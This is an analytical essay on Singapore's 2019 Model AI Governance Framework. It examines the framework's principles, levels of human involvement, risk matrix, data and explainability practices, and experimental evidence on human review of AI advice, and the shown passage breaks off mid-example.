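# Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, First Edition (January 2019)

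## From the 2018 discussion paper to the first edition: aims, scope and two principles

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) is voluntary guidance for companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) and Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released the first edition for public consultation and trial use on 23 January 2019, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Its two principles are that AI decision-making should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be "human-centric". Most of the text describes practical measures in four areas of a company's work, from board oversight to dealings with customers. A second edition replaced it in January 2020.

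The two publishers, IMDA and the PDPC, are legally one body, because section 5 of the *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* designates IMDA as the PDPC. The PDPC administers the Act, which governs how organisations collect, use and disclose personal data. The Act's stated purpose covers both the right of individuals to protect their data and the need of organisations to use it for purposes that a reasonable person would think appropriate. The Act's main duties do not bind public agencies. IMDA also regulates telecommunications and media and is responsible for developing Singapore's digital economy, so the same body polices companies' use of data and encourages them to adopt AI.

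### The discussion paper and the case for a light touch

The framework grew out of three linked initiatives that Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information announced on 5 June 2018. IMDA's fact sheet, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018), lists a discussion paper by the PDPC, an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, and a five-year research programme at Singapore Management University. The paper was meant to give government, companies and consumers common definitions for discussion. The Council would use it to frame its deliberations, consult companies, investors and consumer advocates, and help the government write voluntary standards and codes. The university opened its research centre that September with a grant of S$4.5 million, according to the centre's own working paper, *How to address the AI Governance discussion* (Remolina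 and Seah, 2019).

The PDPC's *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018) argued for governance that is technology-neutral and "light-touch". The PDPC reasoned that because AI was still new, premature government rules could hinder it or distort its development. Companies still needed to know what regulators expected of them, and consumers needed grounds for trusting decisions made with the help of AI. The PDPC therefore wanted a clear baseline of explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centricity, and hoped that the private sector would build voluntary frameworks and codes of practice on it. It did not rule out regulation, since it said the baseline could come from "policies and regulations".

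Tan (2018), the PDPC's Commissioner at the time, made the same case in *Keynote Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Commissioner of PDPC*. He warned an audience of privacy professionals that stringent data protection law may stifle innovation, while silence from the regulator may leave the public distrustful and slow to take up new services. Tan said Singapore saw "a viable middle ground".

Much of this depends on whether companies want consumer trust enough to do what no law requires. Neither the paper nor the speech offers evidence that they do. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI's *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019), a submission by data scientists, academics and others to the later consultation, gives a reason for doubt: the measures take time and money, and a company is less likely to adopt them if it believes its rivals are ignoring them and rushing to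 market.

The PDPC called its approach "accountability-based". It wanted an organisation to be able to explain to a regulator or the person affected how it reached a decision. Yeong (2019), in *Keynote Speech by Deputy Commissioner, Mr Yeong Zee Kin*, described 2019 as the year of a "pivot from compliance to accountability" in Singapore's data protection practice generally, not only in AI.

The PDPC set out its proposal in four stages:

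- **Identifying objectives.** A company settles what its governance is for: being able to explain its AI or at least verify that it works as intended, keeping good records of its data, and communicating openly.
- **Selecting organisational governance measures.** It chooses from seven groups of practices, among them internal oversight, risk assessment, periodic review, audit trails and the regular tuning of models.
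- **Considering consumer relationship management.** It decides what to disclose and explain, whether customers may opt out, and how they can send feedback or ask for a review.
- **Building a decision-making and risk assessment framework.** It weighs the probability and severity of harm to a customer and chooses how far a person should take part in the decision.

### The Advisory Council and the Davos release

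V.K. Rajah, a former Attorney-General, chaired the Advisory Council. Its other ten members included executives from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, the bank DBS and the state investment company Temasek, along with a university professor and the founders of smaller firms. The council first met on 30 November 2018. IMDA's *Inaugural Meeting of Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI* (2018) records many suggestions for improving the draft and a call for wider consultation on it. The draft became the first edition less than eight weeks after the meeting.

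S Iswaran, the minister responsible, gave two reasons for launching the framework at Davos (IMDA, *Transcript of Interview with Minister S Iswaran at the World Economic Forum*, 2019). Singapore wanted comments from the industry and government leaders who meet there, and the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a partner in the work, could spread the framework among businesses. Iswaran stressed that the framework did not set prescriptive rules, since AI was "too new and too nascent to have very firm rules". Companies would apply the measures and report back, and the government would learn from them what might eventually become regulation.

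When asked whether the framework might drive companies away, Iswaran answered that industry had helped to shape it and should find most of it within the bounds of what companies already considered important. That is reassuring to investors, but guidance that companies find comfortable may also change little of what they do. IMDA (2019) announced in the Davos press release that it and the Forum's centre would develop a "measurement matrix" with which regulators and certification bodies could assess whether an organisation was deploying AI responsibly, which could provide some outside check. The PDPC invited comments on the text until 30 June 2019 (*A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Public Consultation*, 2019).

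### Whom the first edition addresses, and what it leaves out

The first edition keeps many of the discussion paper's practices but reorders them. It no longer treats objectives as a separate stage, and it moves the weighing of harm from last place to second. In 2020, the PDPC renamed two of the four areas to describe their contents more accurately.

| Area in the first edition (2019) | Main source in the discussion paper (2018) | Title in the second edition (2020) |
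|---|---|---|
| Internal Governance Structures and Measures | Second stage, on oversight and risk | Unchanged |
| Determining AI Decision-Making Model | Fourth stage | Determining the Level of Human Involvement in AI-augmented Decision-making |
| Operations Management | Second stage, on data and systems; parts of the first | Unchanged |
| Customer Relationship Management | Third stage | Stakeholder Interaction and Communication |

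The first edition also renamed the parties. "AI Developers", the PDPC's 2018 term for companies that make products with AI in them, became "AI Solution Providers", and "User Companies", which use those products, became "Organisations". The definitions stayed similar, and a company that builds its own AI counts as both. More importantly, the first edition directs its recommendations at the organisation that deploys the AI, whereas the discussion paper also gave developers tasks, such as designing explainability into their systems and scoring the reliability of training data. Under the first edition, an organisation that cannot explain a system itself should ask its provider for help.

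The PDPC meant the guidance for organisations "deploying AI solutions at scale", in any sector and with any kind of algorithm. It conceded that the advice on data is less suited to simple decision trees than to models that learn from large datasets. It also excluded organisations that deploy updated off-the-shelf software that happens to now include AI features. This exclusion was new, as the discussion paper had expressly told buyers of off-the-shelf systems that its model of the deployment process could help them understand risks such as bias hidden in training data.

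The Non-Profit Working Group objected that many organisations rent their AI from outside vendors, and that nobody can guarantee how such a product will behave in a new use. It wanted companies to check these products before buying them. Read literally, the exclusion is narrower than the group feared. It covers ordinary software that gains AI through an update, but not products that companies buy for their AI. Still, if a recruitment package began to rank applicants after an update, the exclusion would put the employer outside the framework, even though the PDPC wrote a few paragraphs later that organisations should use the framework if they rely on AI predictions to make decisions that affect individuals.

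The PDPC also dropped its definition of harm from the first edition. In a footnote to the discussion paper, it had counted physical, psychological, emotional and economic harm, but in the first edition it wrote that the definition depends on context and varies by sector. There is some reason for this, since a wrong diagnosis and a wrong clothing recommendation have little in common. But companies use their estimate of harm to decide how much human involvement they need, and a company that defines harm for itself can leave out distress, for example, and still follow the text.

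The PDPC deliberately left legal liability for AI, intellectual property and data sharing between organisations out of the framework, along with effects on society such as those on employment, competition and unequal access to AI. It referred liability and the social questions to the university's research centre or other forums. It also left out the risk of catastrophic failure after a cyber-attack on an organisation that depends heavily on AI, though it said organisations remain responsible for the safety and reliability of what they sell. The Non-Profit Working Group thought the exclusions of social effects and cyber-attacks were too broad. It argued that effects on society were a main reason for having a framework at all, and that the PDPC could have pointed companies to known defences against attacks on AI systems.

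A company that follows the framework must still comply with every existing law, and the first edition does not promise immunity or a lighter penalty. However, the company's records can help it show that it had the kind of accountable practices for managing and protecting data that the Personal Data Protection Act and the OECD's privacy principles call for. Remolina and Seah regard this as an incentive to join the pilot. A company could not expect the same help with a claim outside data protection, such as one over a dangerous product.

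### Explainable, transparent and fair

In 2018 the PDPC wrote that decisions made by AI, or with its assistance, should be explainable, transparent and fair, so that the people affected would trust them. Under the first edition, organisations using AI should ensure that "the decision-making process is explainable, transparent and fair". This wording makes clear who has to act, which the earlier wording did not, and applies the three adjectives to the process instead of the decision. A lender might document its process thoroughly, apply it consistently, and still refuse loans to one group far more often than the facts justify. That result would be unfair under the 2018 wording, but would breach the 2019 wording only if a fair process has to yield fair results. The PDPC probably did not intend to narrow the principle, since IMDA still wrote in the Davos release of decisions that are "fair to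 consumers".

The explanation of the principle also became shorter. The discussion paper had given each adjective its own paragraph, made up largely of questions for companies. These asked whether they could explain a decision and the data behind it in non-technical terms, how they would tell customers when AI had played a part, and what practices would prevent unintentional discrimination. The PDPC tied transparency to responsibility along the whole chain, with developers, data scientists, application builders and user companies each accountable for their own part. It treated fairness as a matter of the training data, the algorithm and the choice of model.

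In 2019 the PDPC replaced all this with an admission that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness "are impossible to attain", and said organisations should strive to use AI in a way that reflects the objectives of the principle. The concession is reasonable, because some AI predictions are hard to explain fully, as the PDPC noted in the same chapter, and a standard that nobody can meet is of little use to a company that wants to follow it. But the principle sets no minimum, so companies can report that they strove whether they tried a little or a lot. The Non-Profit Working Group proposed that organisations develop metrics for all three qualities, so that they could track their progress and others could see it.

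The group's sharper complaint was that the PDPC should define fairness more clearly in the main text. It suggested distinguishing fairness between groups from fairness to an individual, and linking the word to discrimination from the start. The first edition does define fairness once, in the operations management section, in a list of helpful practices for models that a company cannot explain. There the PDPC recommended "counterfactual fairness testing", under which a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. This definition is precise enough to guide a test, but it covers only fairness to individuals and does not appear in the guiding principles. The group's objection therefore applies to the fairness principle, though not entirely to the whole document.

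### Human-centric

The other principle became shorter and, in one respect, broader. In 2018 the PDPC had defined human-centric design as design that puts the individual customer or consumer "front and centre". It linked this to beneficence, or "do no harm", and made four points: decisions should try to benefit or assist people; they should cause no foreseeable harm, or at least minimise it where a greater good makes some harm necessary; companies should identify the tangible benefits and communicate them; and AI systems and robots should not injure anyone. One example was a factory robot whose arm stops when a person enters its working zone.

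The first edition drops the four points and the illustrations from the principle. It states instead that people's interests, among them safety and well-being, should be "the primary considerations" when organisations design, develop or deploy AI. This protects bystanders and employees as well as customers, but it gives designers less to check a product against.

The Non-Profit Working Group called this principle laudable when described in full, but called the term "human-centric" by itself "extremely vague". It argued that almost any technology is centred on humans in some way, giving the example of an advertising system that understands smokers' preferences very well and uses them to sell cigarettes. It proposed testing the term by asking what AI system a well-intentioned company might build that is *not* human-centric. If no answer comes readily, the term is too broad to govern with. The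 group pointed to the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of ethics for research on human subjects, as a model of firmer language. The report's principles include beneficence and respect for persons.

This seems right as a criticism of the label. The full sentence is rather better, because the word "primary" rules out some conduct, such as a cigarette campaign that puts sales before smokers' health. But it gives no way to rank the interests of different people. If a system makes a service cheaper for most customers and worse for a few, its maker can claim in good faith to have put human interests first. The PDPC came closer to a usable constraint elsewhere in the text, where it advised organisations to consider alternatives without AI if the cost of implementing AI ethically outweighs the expected benefits. Under that advice, an organisation that finds the cost too high would forgo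 AI rather than lower its ethical standards.

### Whose principles, and what the glossary adds

The PDPC also wrote that it did not set out to propose "another set" of ethical principles, since many were already in circulation. The Non-Profit Working Group replied that the framework does advocate a core set, namely explainability, fairness, transparency and human-centricity. Both statements can be true if the PDPC meant only that its principles were not new. The PDPC's revised *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) makes this explicit, saying that it does not aim to articulate "a new set" of principles but converts existing and common ones into practices. The new wording resolves the apparent contradiction, but the group's practical point still holds because a company has to work out what the chosen principles require.

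Some of the missing content is in Annex B of the first edition, which is titled "Glossary" although its entries are instructions, not definitions. The PDPC distilled the 21 entries, grouped under 11 headings, from industry comments and from documents by an engineers' association, a software trade body and a group of researchers on algorithmic fairness. Three concern fairness: ensure that algorithmic decisions create no discriminatory or unjust impacts across lines such as race and sex, build in monitoring to avoid unintentional discrimination, and consult people of diverse backgrounds when developing a system. Six concern human-centricity and well-being. These include avoiding practices that disproportionately disadvantage vulnerable groups, letting users keep control over their data, and causing no foreseeable harm, or as little as possible. The last of these nearly repeats the wording of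 the 2018 rule.

These entries would answer much of the criticism if they had any authority. The rule on foreseeable harm covers the cigarette advertiser more directly than the word "human-centric" does, and the first fairness entry makes the link with discrimination that the principle omits. The Non-Profit Working Group called the three fairness entries "well-put and critical" and asked the PDPC to move them, or something equivalent, into the main text. But under the annex, organisations "may consider" adopting entries where relevant and desired, so a company can follow the whole voluntary framework and ignore the annex. The PDPC also warned that the framework does not address all the entries, but did not identify the ones it leaves out.

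The PDPC kept that arrangement in 2020. It retitled the list "For Reference: A Compilation of Existing AI Ethical Principles" and added two entries, one on accountability and one on the overall well-being of the user, bringing the total to 23 under 12 headings. It added the words "as far as possible" to the principle on decision-making and left the human-centric principle unchanged.

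## Internal governance and the level of human involvement, with the example of an online food shop

### Duties, the board and risk controls

The first of the four areas concerns who inside a company answers for its AI. Under the first edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, a company can manage AI risks through its existing risk management system, and can deal with ethical questions through its corporate values and an ethics review board or something similar. The PDPC did not ask companies to set up a new department. Where central control works badly, a company can build ethical considerations into daily operational decisions. The PDPC called the support and participation of top management and the board "crucial", but gave the board no specific task, such as approving high-risk systems.

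The company should then allocate duties to suitable staff or departments. One duty is to manage the risks, which includes working out who is most vulnerable, how a decision could affect them and how to get their feedback, as well as choosing the level of human involvement and managing how the company trains and selects its models. Other duties are to maintain and monitor the models in use, review how the company communicates with customers, and make sure that staff who work with the AI can interpret its output. The PDPC also suggested considering a coordinating body, with relevant expertise and members from across the company, "if necessary and possible".

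The risk controls are mostly ordinary management practices applied to AI. The company makes reasonable efforts to check that its training data suit the purpose, and manages the risk that they are inaccurate or biased. It sets up reporting so that the right level of management knows how the AI is performing. Software can do part of this monitoring, and a system can give a confidence level for each prediction. When key staff leave, the company makes sure they pass on what they know. It reviews the whole arrangement periodically, and whenever the company's structure or key staff change significantly.

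In its 2018 discussion paper, the PDPC suggested a mechanism for reviewing decisions in processes without human oversight. It also wanted companies to define triggers for a fresh review, such as a significant change to the system or its models. The 2019 list includes neither, although someone still has a general duty to review deployed models. The first omission seems more serious, because a company most needs someone to check actual decisions when a system runs unsupervised.

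The Non-Profit Working Group on AI wanted the framework to add staff training in AI ethics as well as in the technology, because engineers often do not learn to think about the social effects of their work. It also wanted employees to be able to report problems confidentially, with protection against reprisal. This second addition would fill a gap, because under the PDPC's scheme reports of problems go up through management, and the managers who receive them may be the ones who chose the system.

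The second edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* includes a company example that shows a stronger form of these duties. The payments company Mastercard scores the risk of each proposed AI project, and a Governance Council chaired by an executive vice president reviews those that score high. Low-risk projects go ahead without the council's review, so it is important that the initial score is accurate.

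### From commercial objective to risk assessment

In the framework's second area, a company decides what it wants commercially from AI before deploying it, such as more consistent decisions, lower costs or new product features, and then weighs this objective against the risks of using AI in its decisions. The PDPC noted that these risks vary with the place and the use. For example, one country may accept gaming advertisements that another does not, and recommending products in an online mall may carry less risk than offering algorithmic trading to sophisticated investors.

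The company's own values guide this weighing, and the PDPC expected that they could reflect the norms of the society where the company operates. The company may still go ahead with a planned use that conflicts with those values, but it should do so deliberately and record its reasons. It documents the whole process in a risk impact assessment, which it reviews periodically, and keeps a response plan in case its safeguards fail. The PDPC pointed out that the assessment would help the company answer challenges from individuals, other businesses and regulators.

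This is the clearest example of the accountability-based approach, and it also shows the approach's weakness. A company that values growth above caution can weigh its objective against its risks, decide in favor of the objective, and document the decision properly. The Non-Profit Working Group proposed firmer measures. Companies would estimate how often the AI would wrongly accept or reject something, compare this with how often people make the same errors in the same task, and use the comparison to set the amount of human oversight. They would also list the groups they intend not to discriminate against. Either measure would give an outsider something to check besides whether a document exists.

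### Three levels of human involvement

The PDPC distinguished three levels, and illustrated each with an example.

With a *human-in-the-loop*, the AI only makes recommendations, and none is carried out until a person acts on it. For example, a doctor may use AI to identify possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition, but the doctor makes the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. The AI must give the person enough information to make an informed decision, such as the factors behind a recommendation and their weights.

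In a *human-out-of-the-loop* system, the AI decides and acts, and nobody can override it. For example, an airline might use one model to forecast demand and likely disruptions, then feed the forecasts into another program that optimises the flight schedule without human involvement.

With a *human-over-the-loop*, a person can adjust the AI while it runs. A satellite navigation system plans a route and offers alternatives, and the driver can change the parameters during the trip, for instance if there is unexpected congestion.

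The PDPC has defined this last level in three ways. In 2018, it meant that a person had already made a choice and relied on the system for ways to carry it out, as when a driver enters a destination and the system suggests routes. In 2019, the defining feature became the ability to adjust parameters during execution. In 2020, the PDPC kept that ability and added a supervisory role, in which the person monitors the system and can take over when something unexpected or undesirable happens, such as a model failure. All three versions use the navigation example.

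The three definitions describe different jobs. In a bank, the 2018 definition would fit an officer who has decided to lend and asks the system to suggest terms. The 2019 definition would fit a manager who can change the minimum credit score while the system processes applications. Only the 2020 definition would also require that manager to watch the results and step in if, for example, refusals suddenly doubled. The navigation example fits the 2020 definition rather badly, since a driver who chooses among routes suggested by the AI is close to being in the loop.

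The Non-Profit Working Group complained more broadly that the PDPC wrote only about AI that makes decisions. Chatbots, translation and image generation do not fit that description easily, and the group thought that even product recommendations, which the PDPC chose for its worked example, did not fit it neatly.

### The matrix and the online food shop

A company chooses the level of human involvement by placing its decision on a two-by-two grid, the probability-severity matrix. One axis is the probability that the decision will harm the person it concerns, and the other is the severity of that harm. Each axis is divided only into "low" and "high", and the PDPC did not define the boundary between them. The matrix also leaves out harm that arises only in aggregate, although the PDPC had warned a few paragraphs earlier that the market may become more volatile for everyone if enough investors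 follow the same stock recommendation algorithm.

For safety-critical systems, the company should also ensure that a person can take control, and that the AI gives that person enough information to make meaningful decisions, or to shut the system down safely where control is not available. This is the only firm limit on the company's choice, and it appears to exclude human-out-of-the-loop for such systems. In 2020, the PDPC softened this rule by changing "should ensure" to "it would be prudent".

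In the PDPC's example, an online shop wants to automate its recommendations of food products, using each customer's browsing and purchase history. The assessment goes as follows:

1. The shop defines harm as the effect of recommending products that do not meet the customer's perceived needs.
2. It rates the severity as low, because customers decide for themselves whether to buy.
3. It leaves the probability open, since this depends on how well the AI works.
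4. It chooses human-out-of-the-loop, because low severity is enough to settle the matter.

The shop can review this choice regularly. In the PDPC's example, the system might keep promoting sugary drinks to certain customers. The PDPC wrote that, given heightened concern about diabetes, the shop should consider tuning the model to promote these drinks less.

The sugary drinks in the example do not fit the assessment that precedes them. A customer who likes sweet drinks and is recommended more of them has a perceived need met, so the shop's definition of harm does not cover this case. The shop can identify the problem only if it changes that definition to include health. The argument that customers choose for themselves then also looks weaker, since they chose the drinks too. The remedy is to change the model and leave the level of human involvement as it was. The example shows that a company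 may need to revisit what it counts as harm, as well as how much harm there is. The PDPC removed the drinks from the second edition, where the shop reassesses severity and probability as norms evolve.

The PDPC acknowledged that this was a simple illustration and invited companies to try the method on harder cases.

### A harder case: refusing a loan

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications for small-business loans in a year. Its AI system refuses 2,000 of them, 40 of them mistakenly, because the applicants would have repaid. Each mistake costs the applicant S$30,000 in lost business. (All the figures for this bank are invented.) An applicant's chance of a mistaken refusal is 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%, but the loss could ruin a small firm. The decision seems to belong in the cell for high severity and low probability.

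The first edition has no rule for that cell of the matrix. The bank could have a loan officer confirm all 2,000 refusals, which at 15 minutes each would take 500 hours a year. It could also let the system run while a manager watches and adjusts it, or automate the refusals completely. The PDPC wrote only that the organisation uses the matrix to identify "the required level of human involvement", so the bank could choose any of these options and say it had used the matrix that way.

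In the food shop example, the low severity of harm determined the level of human involvement, whatever the probability. By the same reasoning, high severity might require human involvement whatever the probability, though the PDPC did not draw that conclusion. A bank could just as reasonably multiply probability by severity, which gives an expected loss of S$120 per application. That is far more than a bad food recommendation could cost, but the bank cannot determine from this figure alone how much supervision is justified.

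The bank might also dispute the severity of the harm. In the first edition, the PDPC wrote that an autonomous decision has a greater impact in medical diagnosis than in processing a bank loan. Elsewhere it described a loan refusal as reversible if the applicant can provide more evidence of creditworthiness, though it added that a poor credit rating may lead similar lenders to refuse as well. A bank that stressed the first two remarks could rate the harm as low and fully automate its decisions, like the food shop. In 2020 the PDPC replaced the loan with a product recommendation in its comparison with medical diagnosis, which removed one of these arguments.

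The discussion paper gave slightly more guidance. It placed the matrix last, and the PDPC intended the result to help a company calibrate its governance measures and its dealings with customers. If both probability and severity were high, the PDPC wrote, the company "may decide" that human-in-the-loop was appropriate, and should then attend to repeatability (consistent results) and traceability (good records). The PDPC added in a footnote that a company does not admit a high risk of harm by keeping a person in the loop. The first edition omits this guidance, so the whole upper row of the matrix lacks a recommended level, apart from the rule on safety-critical systems.

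*AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which also uses bank loans as an example, proposes a risk-based framework with a firmer rule. It rates loans by how much the AI influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Both are high, so a loan officer or risk manager makes the final decision, taking into account circumstances such as a recent change of job, and can suspend the system if it shows systemic bias. The rating does not include probability, so the difficult cell does not arise, but this also means that even very high accuracy does not lower a system's rating.

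In 2020, the PDPC explained that the probability and severity of harm are generally among the more important factors in deciding the level of human involvement, but not the only ones. In a footnote, it added three more: whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it is reversible and the person can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful. In high-speed financial trading, for example, a person cannot approve each trade. The ride-hailing company Grab similarly explained that it leaves people out of trip allocation because it makes more than 5,000 allocations a minute and a poor one does little or no harm.

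For the invented bank, these factors conflict. The harm is financial and partly reversible, which favours automation, but staff could clearly check about eight refusals per working day, which favours human review. The longer list makes a bank less likely to overlook something relevant, but the PDPC did not say how to weigh the factors, so two careful banks could still reach opposite answers.

### Whether human review corrects the AI

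Suppose the bank puts a loan officer in the loop. In its advice on letting customers ask for a review, the PDPC reasoned that if a person reviews a partly automated decision before confirming it, the result is "no different than a non-AI decision" (paragraph 3.36b). By this reasoning, an applicant whom the officer turned down would have a weaker case for a review than one whom the system refused by itself. The discussion paper had made a similar point about disclosure, that a company with a person in the loop might decide it need not tell customers much about its internal processes.

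The Non-Profit Working Group objected that the AI influences a person's choice by generating the options, which may not be the ones the person would have thought of alone. It also raised the risk of complacency, citing the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. The group warned against a blanket denial of further review for decisions a human had already reviewed. It argued that the need for further review should depend on whether the AI was explainable and whether the reviewer understood how it had produced its options.

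Recent experiments mostly support the objection. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the closest to the bank example. The researchers asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. Some had advice from a "generic" AI trained for accuracy, some had advice from an AI designed to be fair on gender and nationality, and some had no advice. The researchers could score each choice because they knew the applicants' real performance from earlier laboratory tasks.

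Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The generic AI favoured men and Germans, and its advice shifted participants' choices against women and Italians. If human review made a decision equivalent to one made without AI, this shift should not have occurred.

The reviewers also gained little from the AI's accuracy. Bankers who saw the generic AI's advice earned an average of 109.8 points from a loan of 100, against 109.1 for those without AI. They would have earned 119.8 if they had always followed the advice. They rejected enough good recommendations to lose most of the benefit, while still adopting some of the AI's bias. The task was simpler than real lending, and participants criticised the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the advice, so the effects may differ in size at a real bank.

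A study of recruiters, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), found a milder version of the same pattern. On a measure of gender fairness where higher is better, the AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. After recruiters reviewed them, the score was 0.791, slightly below the 0.813 for recruiters who searched manually.

The evidence is less favourable for the PDPC's own example of the doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so these figures measure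 how radiologists respond to bad advice, not how often they would receive it in a hospital.

There is also good evidence on the other side. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. Each student reviewed 12 cases against a list of legal requirements, and the researchers randomly gave some of the students recommendations from an AI assistant. The assisted students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than the unaided students. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students avoided.

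The difference is probably due to how easily the reviewer can check the advice. The court assistant attached a quotation or table from the case file to each recommendation, so a student could check whether the AI had the date of the last payment right. The students also had ten minutes per case, while court staff average about four. No document in a loan file can show in the same way whether an applicant will repay. The PDPC wanted the AI to supply the factors it used and their weights. But Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations of this general kind made people more likely to accept wrong advice, while evidence they could verify made them less likely to accept it.

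*Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on people who checked AI-generated suggestions, found that participants corrected the AI less often when a correction took extra work. If the bank's officer can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a justification to overturn it, the bank should expect the officer to overturn few refusals. To find out how much the review achieves, the bank could have officers decide a sample of applications without seeing the AI's recommendation and compare the results.

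The PDPC dropped the "no different" sentence from the second edition. That edition still suggested that companies consider offering a review of any AI decision that materially affects someone, but it specifically called human review reasonable only for fully autonomous decisions. So if a bank officer took a few seconds to confirm an AI's refusal, the applicant could ask for a review, but the text would give the bank little reason to agree.

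## Data, models and customers, with the example of a hospital bill estimator

### Where the data come from and how they mislead

The third area, operations management, concerns the data and models behind an AI system. The first edition of the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* describes the work in three stages: staff clean and format raw data, apply algorithms until they have a useful model, and build that model into an application. Each model should have an owner inside the company who decides whether to deploy it.

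The company should know the lineage of its data, or where they came from and what has happened to them since. Suppose a bank discovers that its model has the wrong income for 300 loan applicants. The bank might trace the data back to a supplier's file that lists monthly income as annual, then trace forward from that file to find which other models used it. The PDPC conceded that the origin of some data is hard to establish, for example when a trusted third party has mixed several sources. It asked companies to assess and manage the risk of using such data.

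The PDPC listed eight factors that affect data quality: accuracy, completeness, the credibility of the source, age, relevance to the purpose, how well the company joined separate datasets, whether a machine can read the data, and whether people have filtered, labelled or edited it.

The framework also described two common kinds of bias. Selection bias arises when the data do not represent the conditions in which the model will work. A face recognition system trained only on Asian faces will have this problem in a mixed population, and a weekday vehicle count in the business district will under-represent bicycles in Singapore as a whole. Measurement bias arises when the device used to collect the data skews them, as a camera's colour filter might. The PDPC recommended using varied sources and complete datasets, and warned that removing attributes too early can make bias harder to find.

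These remedies help only with statistical bias. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI objected that the PDPC had confused this with prejudice. It gave the example of Amazon's recruitment tool, which favoured male candidates because it had learned from past résumés that men predominate in the software industry. A more representative sample of the industry would have shown the same pattern.

A company should also train, test and validate a model on separate data, since a model can do well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones. The PDPC suggested testing on different demographic groups to see whether the model systematically favours any of them. It did not explain how validation differs from testing, but developers commonly use validation data to choose between candidate models and save test data for a final check.

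Finally, the company should review its datasets periodically and update them with data from actual use, but this can reinforce an existing bias. For example, a bank learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. If its model wrongly rejects florists, the new data will contain few florists whose repayments could reveal the mistake.

### Explainability and its substitutes

The PDPC called an algorithm explainable if someone can explain how it functions and how it arrives at a particular prediction. But it also wrote that a company can achieve explainable AI by explaining how the algorithms function "and/or" how its decision-making incorporates their predictions. Under the second option, a bank could tell applicants that a loan officer considers a risk score, without explaining the score. The PDPC also accepted that a company may have good reason to withhold information about an algorithm,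 such as protecting trade secrets or keeping fraudsters from evading detection.

Some models, such as neural networks, may be impossible to explain in practice. In its 2018 discussion paper, the PDPC wanted a company using such a model to at least be able to verify that the system performed as expected and within set technical and ethical limits. It suggested methods from ordinary software engineering, including testing, monitoring during operation and mathematical proof, usually with human oversight.

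In 2019 the PDPC replaced verifiability with repeatability, the ability to act or decide consistently in the same scenario. It acknowledged that documenting repeatability "is not an equivalent alternative to explainability". Repeatability is also weaker than verifiability. A system that refuses every florist a loan is repeatable, but it would fail a check against the florists' actual repayment records. The first edition kept parts of verifiability by recommending realistic testing before deployment and active monitoring afterwards. For example, a warehouse robot should be tested around workers in shirts of many colours, in case it has learned that all humans wear white lab coats. But the PDPC no longer presented verification as the minimum for a model that nobody can explain.

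Traceability means documenting the decision-making process in a way that is easy to understand. A company can keep an audit trail or install a recorder that captures all incoming data, as in a self-driving car that logs when the driver took over. The records help with troubleshooting and investigations, and can later serve as training data. The Working Group also wanted monitoring to trigger action. A separate program could shut the AI down if it began to significantly favour one demographic group, and the company could return to an earlier stable version.

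### A counterfactual explanation

The PDPC recognised that a technical explanation of a model may not enlighten "the man in the street", and suggested counterfactuals instead, such as "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower".

In an invented example, a bank's model approves a business only if its average debt is no more than 1.7 times its annual profit. An applicant with a profit of S$30,000 may owe up to S$51,000, but this one owes S$60,000, so the model rejects the application. The bank reruns the application with lower and lower debts until the model approves it, at S$51,000, or 15% less. The bank can do this without knowing the rule, so the method also suits models that are otherwise hard to explain.

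The applicant now has something to aim for, but knows little about the model. The bank could just as truthfully have said that a profit about 18% higher would have been enough. It chooses which to mention, and the PDPC gave no advice on how to choose. The applicant cannot tell from either statement whether 1.7 is a reasonable limit or whether the bank applies it to everyone.

### Testing fairness when race is not in the data

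Counterfactuals can also test whether a decision is fair. The PDPC took its definition of counterfactual fairness, under which a change of demographic group should not alter the decision, almost word for word from the abstract of a paper by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), *Counterfactual Fairness*. The full paper gives a formal version. A is the protected attribute, such as race, X stands for the other facts the company can observe, U for background factors it cannot observe, and Ŷ for the prediction. In slightly simplified notation, the prediction is counterfactually fair if

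P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. The left side is the probability of outcome y for a person with characteristics x and a. The right side is the probability for the same person after a hypothetical change of A to a′, including any effects of that change on X.

Because of the effects on X, deleting race from the data does not remove discrimination. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that cannot observe how aggressively people drive, but knows that aggressive drivers prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, although they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else.

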